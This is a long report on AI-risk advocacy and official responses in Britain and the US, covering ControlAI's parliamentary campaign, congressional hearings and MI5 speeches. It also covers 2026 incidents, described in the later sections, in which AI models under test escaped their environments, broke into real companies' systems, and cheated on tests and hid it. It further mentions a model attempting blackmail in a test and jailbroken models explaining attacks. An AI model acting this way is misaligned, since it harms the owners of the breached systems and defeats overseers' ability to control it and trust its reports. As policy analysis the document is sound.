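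An advocate who starts with extinction may lose a listener who, like JASON, associates the idea with science fiction. But a minister who hears only about cyberattacks may pay for better cyber defences and then consider the problem solved. An MP convinced of the extinction risk in private may also struggle to win over constituents. In a March 2026 trial by the research group Social Change Lab, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and extinction did least to make them willing to act.

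Akash's meetings could have helped settle part of this. The 2023 statement came out on 30 May, while he was holding them, and he mentioned it from then on. If he had recorded how staff reacted before and after its release, he could have roughly tested its effect. He thought the statement had been very useful, but the dialogue includes no such comparison.

### From interest to action in Washington

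The staff Akash met were grateful to have someone answer basic questions, and often seemed worried about extinction. But most had no plans to do anything about it. He said a common reaction was to be glad that someone else was thinking about the problem. In about 10% of offices, the member of Congress was interested in introducing or helping to shape a bill. He counted about four staff members, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help with legislation.

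That is 6–8% of Akash's meetings, whereas a third to a half of briefed lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement. Akash was counting committed allies, and ControlAI's share would probably be smaller by that stricter measure.

A commenter on Akash's account attributed the warm reception to congressional offices hiring many staff for their skill at seeming to listen, and added that the members with the least power are the easiest to meet. Akash agreed that the committees that decide which bills advance are extremely important. He also found that staff wanted to see draft legislation, which he had not brought. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group he later helped, drafted a model bill after meeting with more than 50 staff, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*.

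Some volunteers use an approach close to ControlAI's. The handout in Torres, *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, covers who is warning about AI and why to listen to them, and includes the 2023 statement. It also proposes measures based on existing national security powers, which gives an office something to do after the meeting.

### Who pays the advocates

Listeners can question an advocate's motives as well as a company's. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Fellows worked for the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI, and at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. Another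 fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just proposed licences for AI.

Critics called this a conflict of interest and feared that it would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies now. The arrangement was legal, because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay for such fellows. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported that several new AI think tanks also had links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and counts preventing an AI catastrophe among its leading causes.

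The fellowship funding was small by Washington standards. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for its 2022 group of technology fellows, while five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government that year. The funding later grew. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, a foundation run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023 to the Horizon Institute, which places such fellows.

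A fellow who drafts a senator's briefing has an advantage over an outside lobbyist. The senator should know who pays the fellow, and should also seek advice that doesn't depend on the same donor. If a fellow, a think tank and the organiser of an open letter share a funder, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But the donors want to promote a cause rather than profit from it, and their funding doesn't prove that a particular argument is wrong. Officials who dismissed every warning with a motive behind it would have to ignore both the companies and their critics.

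### ControlAI's pace compared with other campaigns

In 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns in an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. They counted 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. They concluded that ControlAI, with about three people working on the UK Parliament, had run one of the fastest and most efficient campaigns in recent British politics.

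The evaluation is not fully independent. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI. The figures come largely from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft, and the evaluation ends by recommending that people fund ControlAI. The authors disclose these connections and published their figures for others to criticise.

ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses, so only about 46 were MPs.

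| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

By this measure ControlAI matched Zero Hour and was much slower than the other two. The Big Ask asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. If peers and devolved members are counted, ControlAI beats Zero Hour by about two to one, but devolved members can't vote on laws at Westminster.

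The evaluation's stronger argument is that the subject was unfamiliar. Parliament had already passed a climate law when Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public favoured an EU referendum before the People's Pledge started. When ControlAI began, only one serving legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI did well to match an established climate campaign from that starting point.

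ControlAI's success rate also seems to have risen, from about one in three in May 2025 to about one in two, according to Andrea (2026), reporting ControlAI's results. The evaluation gives a rate of 48.5%, which excludes people who signed without a meeting. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings, about 78 people signed after a briefing and 47 signed some other way, for example by email or before the meeting began. More than a third of the signatures may therefore be weak evidence of how persuasive the briefings were. The evaluation attributes only five to ten supporters to letters from constituents.

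The rise could mean that the briefings improved, that AI looked more dangerous by 2026, or that signing became safer once colleagues had signed. The people who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than those who ignored the emails. The 125 supporters were about 9% of all UK parliamentarians, and nobody knows how the others would have responded to a briefing.

ControlAI could learn more by choosing the opening of each briefing at random. García Martínez already reserves about 20% of her pitch for new material. She would need patience, because with 80 listeners in each group, a real difference between rates of one in three and one in two would show up clearly only a little over half the time.

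These accounts also contain almost nothing about defence or intelligence officials. ControlAI concentrated on backbench MPs and peers, although it also briefed the prime minister's office. According to the evaluation, ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI's success with backbenchers can't show whether the same briefing would work on the officials who prepare a minister's papers.

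### What supporters did next

Besides signing, several supporters took up the issue in Parliament. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, and one debate was specifically about an international moratorium. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. Players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" had wished for a plan of this kind.

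Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment. Even if all of them had signed ControlAI's statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who supported the statement. An MP could back emergency powers over data centres without believing that AI might cause extinction. The Commons had not considered the amendment by the time of the May evaluation.

On 8 September Sobel went further and introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI. He used the ten-minute rule, a procedure that gets an idea heard but seldom produces a law without the government's help. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the group included 15 former ministers and a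 former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

The letter is better evidence of conviction than the original statement, because it asked for a ban, which the government opposes, rather than rules that Labour had already promised. Many of its signatories were probably existing supporters of ControlAI, and if so, most of the group's supporters at Westminster have moved to a stronger position. But an MP can sign a letter without defying a party whip.

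Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, took a similar case to the Commons. On 26 October, Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake would call for binding rules and an international agreement that evening. On 18 November, Davies (2026) was still announcing a first Commons debate on the subject in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. Both articles are previews, so they report what Lake wanted but can't show whether he changed any minds.

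Supporters also want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that AI posed an existential risk and that Britain was being left behind in developing it. She said success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. A government could make that investment and tell her it had listened without doing anything to prevent a loss of control.

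## Hearings, speeches and official reactions to the incidents of 2026

ControlAI's briefings mostly reached backbenchers. Intelligence chiefs, committee chairs and presidents have more say over what governments do about AI, and speeches and hearing transcripts record some of their views verbatim. These records are an imperfect guide to what they believe, because public speakers also have voters, allies and rivals in mind. Until July 2026, most of these officials were discussing something that had not yet happened. Then AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and officials had to respond to those incidents as well as to arguments about AI.

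### From human survival to jobs

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind" the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. Altman replied that AI would automate away some jobs and create better ones, and that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. An IBM executive then talked about retraining workers.

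The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, told the senators he did not think Altman's worst fear was unemployment, and that Altman had never told them what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which mentioned the risk of extinction from AI.

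Blumenthal had just read out a very plain warning from Altman, the head of the best-known AI company, and still took it to be about jobs, which he already worried about. He offered that reading only as a guess, though, and Altman could have corrected him in one sentence. Altman may have feared sounding absurd, or he may simply have answered the question. Either way, he didn't use the chance to advertise the power of his product to a national audience, which is slight evidence against the theory that executives talk about extinction to sell AI.

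Later in the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that people in the field might use AI, deliberately or not, to kill everyone, and to suggest two or three reforms. Altman proposed an agency to license powerful systems, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He was more specific about loss of control in this answer than when a senator asked about his fears.

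Blumenthal's own view developed, and he told a later hearing that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy", according to remarks published by his office. In September 2025 he and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit their most advanced systems to federal tests for dangers including loss of control. This was almost ten months before the first disclosures, so at least two senators were already taking the subject seriously.

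### How the head of MI5 hedged

Ken McCallum runs MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and gives a public speech on threats each year. On 16 October 2025 he spent most of it on terrorists, Russia, Iran and China. He came to AI near the end, and began with people who misuse it and with MI5's own uses for it. McCallum (2025), in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, then gave about 130 of more than 2,000 words to autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He qualified almost every sentence:

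| McCallum's words | What the hedge does |
|---|---|
| "potential future risks" | Avoids any claim about today's systems, and any date or probability |
| "the risk of hype and scare-mongering" | Shows that he has already allowed for exaggeration |
| "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" | Declines to predict a machine takeover without calling one impossible |
| "on the whole, a tech optimist" | Separates him from people who oppose AI in general |
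| "you would expect organisations like MI5" to think about this | Changes the question from whether the danger is real to whether studying it is MI5's job |
| "may never 'mean' us harm" | Removes the need for hostile intent |
| "reckless to ignore" | Sets a standard that even an unlikely danger can meet |

McCallum's remark about AI not meaning harm may be the most useful to other officials, because loss of control fits a normal threat assessment worst on the question of intent. Governments already prepare for landslides, which involve no intent either. Officials can also agree with his use of "reckless" while thinking loss of control unlikely, since overtaking on a blind bend is reckless even if the road beyond is clear nine times out of ten.

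McCallum's warning was so cautious that a minister could accept all of it and change nothing. He did not mention extinction, estimate a death toll or propose a measure to fund. He also used the word "may", which has no assigned range in the British government's table of probability words.

The head of MI5 also couldn't control how others used his speech. Insurance Journal (2025), which carried Reuters' report of it, put his words beside a reminder of the *Terminator* films. The House of Lords Library quoted him more soberly in its briefing on autonomous AI, so a peer who wants to raise loss of control can now cite him as well as computer scientists.

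Anne Keast-Butler, who runs the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gave a lecture on 27 May 2026 at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing broke codes during the war. ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) reproduces it. She said that AI agents were becoming more sophisticated and systems more autonomous, and that the latest models were rapidly exposing flaws in technology that society relies on. Her answer was better cyber security, including a planned national defence that would use AI agents to respond at machine speed. She mentioned Turing but not his worry that machines might one day take control.

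Keast-Butler did not discuss autonomous AI escaping control. The omission is interesting because GCHQ knows at least as much about computers as MI5 does, but it is weak evidence that the agency rejects the idea. She wanted businesses to fix their security at once, and a passage on that risk might have distracted them. She did call AI "an unstoppable force", which is hard to reconcile with a policy of halting any of its development.

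### Seven voices at the China committee

Four months before McCallum distanced himself from Hollywood's portrayals of AI, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, played a clip from *The Matrix* at a hearing. He used the film's army of rogue machines to explain AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. Krishnamoorthi used the link with science fiction to make the danger easy to picture, whereas JASON had treated it as a reason for doubt.

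The transcript of that hearing, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows five of the 16 members present, and two of the three witnesses, raising AGI, superintelligence or AI beyond human control:

| Speaker | What they raised | Where China came in |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | AGI that breaks loose | China is trying to dominate AGI, but no country's AI should go out until it is safe |
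| Mark Beall, AI Policy Network | People losing control of superintelligence | Win the commercial race, but consider a narrow dialogue on superintelligence |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | A model that tried blackmail in a test | America can manage such risks at home but not in China |
| Neal Dunn (Republican) | The same blackmail test | Chinese models might behave well for months and then change |
| Ritchie Torres (Democrat) | Superintelligence as a prize | The first country to reach it will probably be this century's superpower |
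| Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | An independent AI that escapes any state | China, Russia and the United States could each lose control |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | AI that does its own research, sometimes beyond human control | America should use it and keep China from doing the same |

Beall, who co-wrote the Gladstone study, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was with China, for commercial and military advantage. He described the second, towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. This was a careful approach to a committee on China, because members could support the programme without giving up the first race.

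Clark's testimony shows how a warning about AI in general can become one about a rival. He said that Anthropic's model had attempted blackmail in an extreme test, and that models from every major laboratory behaved in similar ways. When Dunn asked whether he should be worried, Clark said no, because American companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. He said severe risks could come from Chinese models, where outsiders would not hear about such behaviour. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better". Clark had a point about openness, but publishing a fault doesn't fix it.

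Tokuda came closest to the researchers' warning when she asked whether a loss of control by any state, including her own, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Her five minutes had run out, so she asked for written answers.

A committee that exists to study competition with China will naturally frame AI as a competition, and witnesses prepare accordingly, so the transcript is weak evidence of how Congress as a whole thinks. It does fit the pattern Nathan Sears described, in which rivalry comes first. Even Tokuda first asked whether authoritarian states such as China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and only then extended the question to the United States.

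### Beijing and Ottawa

The third witness, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, suspected that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about AI's risks, but public documents contradict him. In September 2024 a Chinese government standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Its list of future dangers includes AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from people. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang argued at Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes. In September 2025 a revised framework added preventing loss of control to its principles.

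The framework is guidance rather than law, and a government can publish such a document partly to look responsible abroad. It doesn't show that China would slow its own companies. But Chinese officials named the danger more directly in the framework than US intelligence agencies did in their 2026 threat assessment, where the agencies wrote only of the need to "maintain control of the machines". American officials would be wrong to assume that Beijing has never thought about loss of control.

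Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal and is one of the people best qualified to warn about AI, testified to the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons in February 2024 and urged it to pass an AI bill quickly. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. That June the new minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The bill's failure had little to do with Bengio's argument, but the episode suggests that a witness's eminence can get a warning heard without protecting the bill he supports from ordinary politics.

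### Demonstrations in the spring of 2026

By April 2026 members of Congress had a new worry in Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced but limited to selected customers because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A House Oversight subcommittee discussed AI at a roundtable on 16 April. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes the conversation turning existential.

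Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought they might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI was going to kill people. He added that people needed to know much more about how the models work, so the government should seriously fund AI safety research, which is also one of the main things that researchers worried about extinction ask for.

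Extinction was one of many concerns that members raised. Others included fake pornography, leaks of government data, energy use and the risk of a revolution by angry constituents. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action on moral grounds. By some definitions, a model that overrules its operators is a loss of control, though McGuire worried that it would be too scrupulous.

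Demonstrations seem to have made a stronger impression than discussion. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that the two companies gave classified briefings on their hacking models to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. At a separate briefing, members watched models explain how to carry out a shooting or a bombing after someone had tricked the models into ignoring their safety rules. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary", and Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said that Congress was "light years behind". Both had seen the output themselves and were already familiar with such attacks, so they did not have to accept a forecast.

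According to Tech Policy Press, Ogles told a hearing on 4 June that President Trump had ordered three departments two days earlier to develop classified tests of AI's cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework. A year earlier, Beall had asked for classified tests of both weaponization and loss of control. The part of the order that Ogles described covers hacking, which falls under weaponization. His hearing also treated the most advanced models as a matter of cyber attack and defence (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A recap by the committee (2026) stressed American leadership, better basic security in local government and an investigation of Chinese models.

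### When models broke into real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at the end of that month and had reported four by September. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

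People immediately disagreed about what the incident meant. Nate Soares, co-author of a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called it "a warning shot to not make them smarter". Zahra Timsah, who runs a company that sells AI governance tools, compared the missing safeguards to seat belts and brakes, which a car should have before anyone drives it. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) quote both in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*. A government that agreed with Soares would try to limit how capable AI becomes, while one that agreed with Timsah would require stronger test environments.

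The first reactions in Congress were closer to Timsah's. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell said at a hearing on telecommunications networks a week after the disclosure that the federal government and its national laboratories must lead the testing of the most advanced models. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic to ask how the companies monitored their agents and whether the models had evaded safety controls (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). Their questions were about control, but in the letter to Anthropic the lawmakers called the events "cybersecurity incidents".

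The Trump administration said very little in public about the incidents. Three days before the letters, Trump had complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of three AI companies to pause work on new models. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development.

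Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI that month. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported that he did so in the same week that a former Anthropic researcher said leading companies knew AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". CyberScoop reported that he demanded internal documents by 1 October, and that OpenAI pointed to the detailed account it had already published. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief published by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, Toh (2026) urged Congress to look for systemic failures and use them as a basis for regulation.

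### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The witnesses included people who fear the worst from rogue AI, among them Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. Hawley said Altman declined to appear. In 2023, by contrast, a senator had treated Altman's warning about survival as a question about jobs.

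Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, gives the fullest account. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the break-in. He said they had also cheated on their tests and spent days trying to hide it. Anthropic, assessing its own four cases, found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless. Concealment bears on a model's propensities because poor containment explains how a model got out, but not why it would hide what it did.

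Hobbhahn called the incidents "our warning shots". Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how far AI was from communicating in a form people could no longer interpret, and he answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model produce reasoning that was not fully in English or fully understandable. Hobbhahn told the senators that nobody had a reliable technical solution.

Hawley was most interested in making companies liable. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. This would give companies a strong reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it would do less to prevent catastrophes. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, whether a disaster costs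 $500 billion or $50 trillion.

The argument about China also came up in this subcommittee, which deals with disasters. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did, and the Democrat Gary Peters described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego objected that a government which tightly restricts the internet was unlikely to let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. The Chinese framework supports his point, but Ernst could also be right, because Chinese leaders may fear losing control of AI and still refuse to pause while America continues.

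Kurt Gaudette, from the industrial security firm Dragos, gave the most familiar account, which was that AI was making existing attacks on industrial systems faster and easier more than it was creating new ones. An AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility had failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Changing default passwords is good advice for stopping a break-in, whoever is behind it, but it doesn't help a government judge whether the next model will attempt one without instructions.

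### Cyber attack or loss of control

One reading of these events is that they made loss of control credible to officials. On another, officials absorbed them as a new kind of cyber threat and left extinction aside. The main official responses point in different directions:

| Response in 2026 | From | Danger it mainly concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests of cyber capability, June | The US president | Hacking with AI |
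| Letters to companies, August | House Democrats | Containment and monitoring of models |
| Investigation and hearing, September | Hawley and his subcommittee | Agents that act without permission, and who pays for the damage |
| Superintelligence ban bill, September | Sanders and Casar | AI too powerful for people to control |
| AI Threat Assessment Centre, October | MI5 | A range of AI risks, launched amid warnings about hostile states and terrorists |

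McCallum announced the centre in his next annual speech, on 13 October 2026. He warned that AI was "supercharging" security threats, according to Khanna's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) also led with states and terrorists, and Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) listed AI alongside Iran and Russia. The commentator Dominic Adler singled out drones and biological weapons in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (2026). How useful the centre is against loss of control will depend on whether its analysts study AI systems that nobody is directing, as McCallum said in 2025 that MI5 should.

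The second reading fits the executives better, since their measures mostly concern what people can do with AI. The first fits a group of legislators who spoke openly about rogue systems, but whose letters, hearings and bills are not binding. The division was similar in Britain, where more than 70 parliamentarians asked for a ban on superintelligence in September and the government refused.

Both groups can defend their interpretation, partly because definitions of loss of control differ. The incidents arguably meet the European Union's definition, because the models acted outside their developers' control for a time. They fall well short of the definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026, because people regained control without extreme cost.

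The less likely the incidents would be if AI were merely unreliable software in badly sealed tests, the more they should change an official's mind. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is heading for a serious loss of control, and that break-ins like these would be 90% likely in that case. If they would be 60% likely otherwise, the official's estimate should rise only to about 14%. If they would be 10% likely otherwise, it should rise to 50%. Evidence that the agents hid their cheating supports the higher estimate, and evidence that the tests were misconfigured supports the lower one.

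Treating the incidents as a cyber problem gives them to agencies with staff, money and legal powers, and a well-sealed test environment helps against a rogue model as well as a criminal. But a cyber agency asks how the intruder got in and how to keep the next one out. Someone also has to ask why the model tried, and whether a more capable one would try harder.

### Other reasons for the change

Models such as Mythos also gained new hacking ability in 2026. This explains Trump's June order better than the incidents do, because the order came before the first disclosure. Blumenthal and Hawley's bill was older than the order.

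Congressional elections on 3 November gave candidates a reason to respond to public worry about AI, and the letters in August came only from Democrats. But Hawley, a Republican, was not on the ballot because he had won a new term in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined more than 1,100 technology workers in signing a letter that asked the US government to support international efforts to manage the pace of AI development, while others in the AI industry were funding campaigns against its critics. In Britain, ControlAI had been recruiting parliamentarians since late 2024, so the incidents can explain only part of their support for a ban.

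The Institute for Security and Technology's survey is the best available baseline for officials' private views. It closed on 15 July, the week before OpenAI's disclosure. If the same people answered again and raised their estimates for AI outside human control, but not for extinction, that would support the view that they saw the incidents as serious but survivable. Other events that summer could also explain the rise.

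### A pause for codebreaking

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model had never done so. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and included no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

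The models were following instructions to attack, so the result is evidence of their capability but not of what they would do unprompted. The summer's incidents are some evidence of propensity, and the faulty test environments show how an opportunity can arise. There is now recent evidence relevant to each of the three conditions for loss of control in the International AI Safety Report 2026, though none of it shows that people would be unable to regain control.

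A few days later The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

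If the report is right, the NSA was willing to ask leading AI companies to stop a line of research before anyone had been harmed. The agency already knew how to judge this kind of danger. It makes and breaks codes, can check a mathematical weakness for itself, and knows which foreign services would exploit one. Researchers who warn about loss of control can't yet offer officials a danger in their own field, a weakness they can check, or a known adversary who would exploit it.
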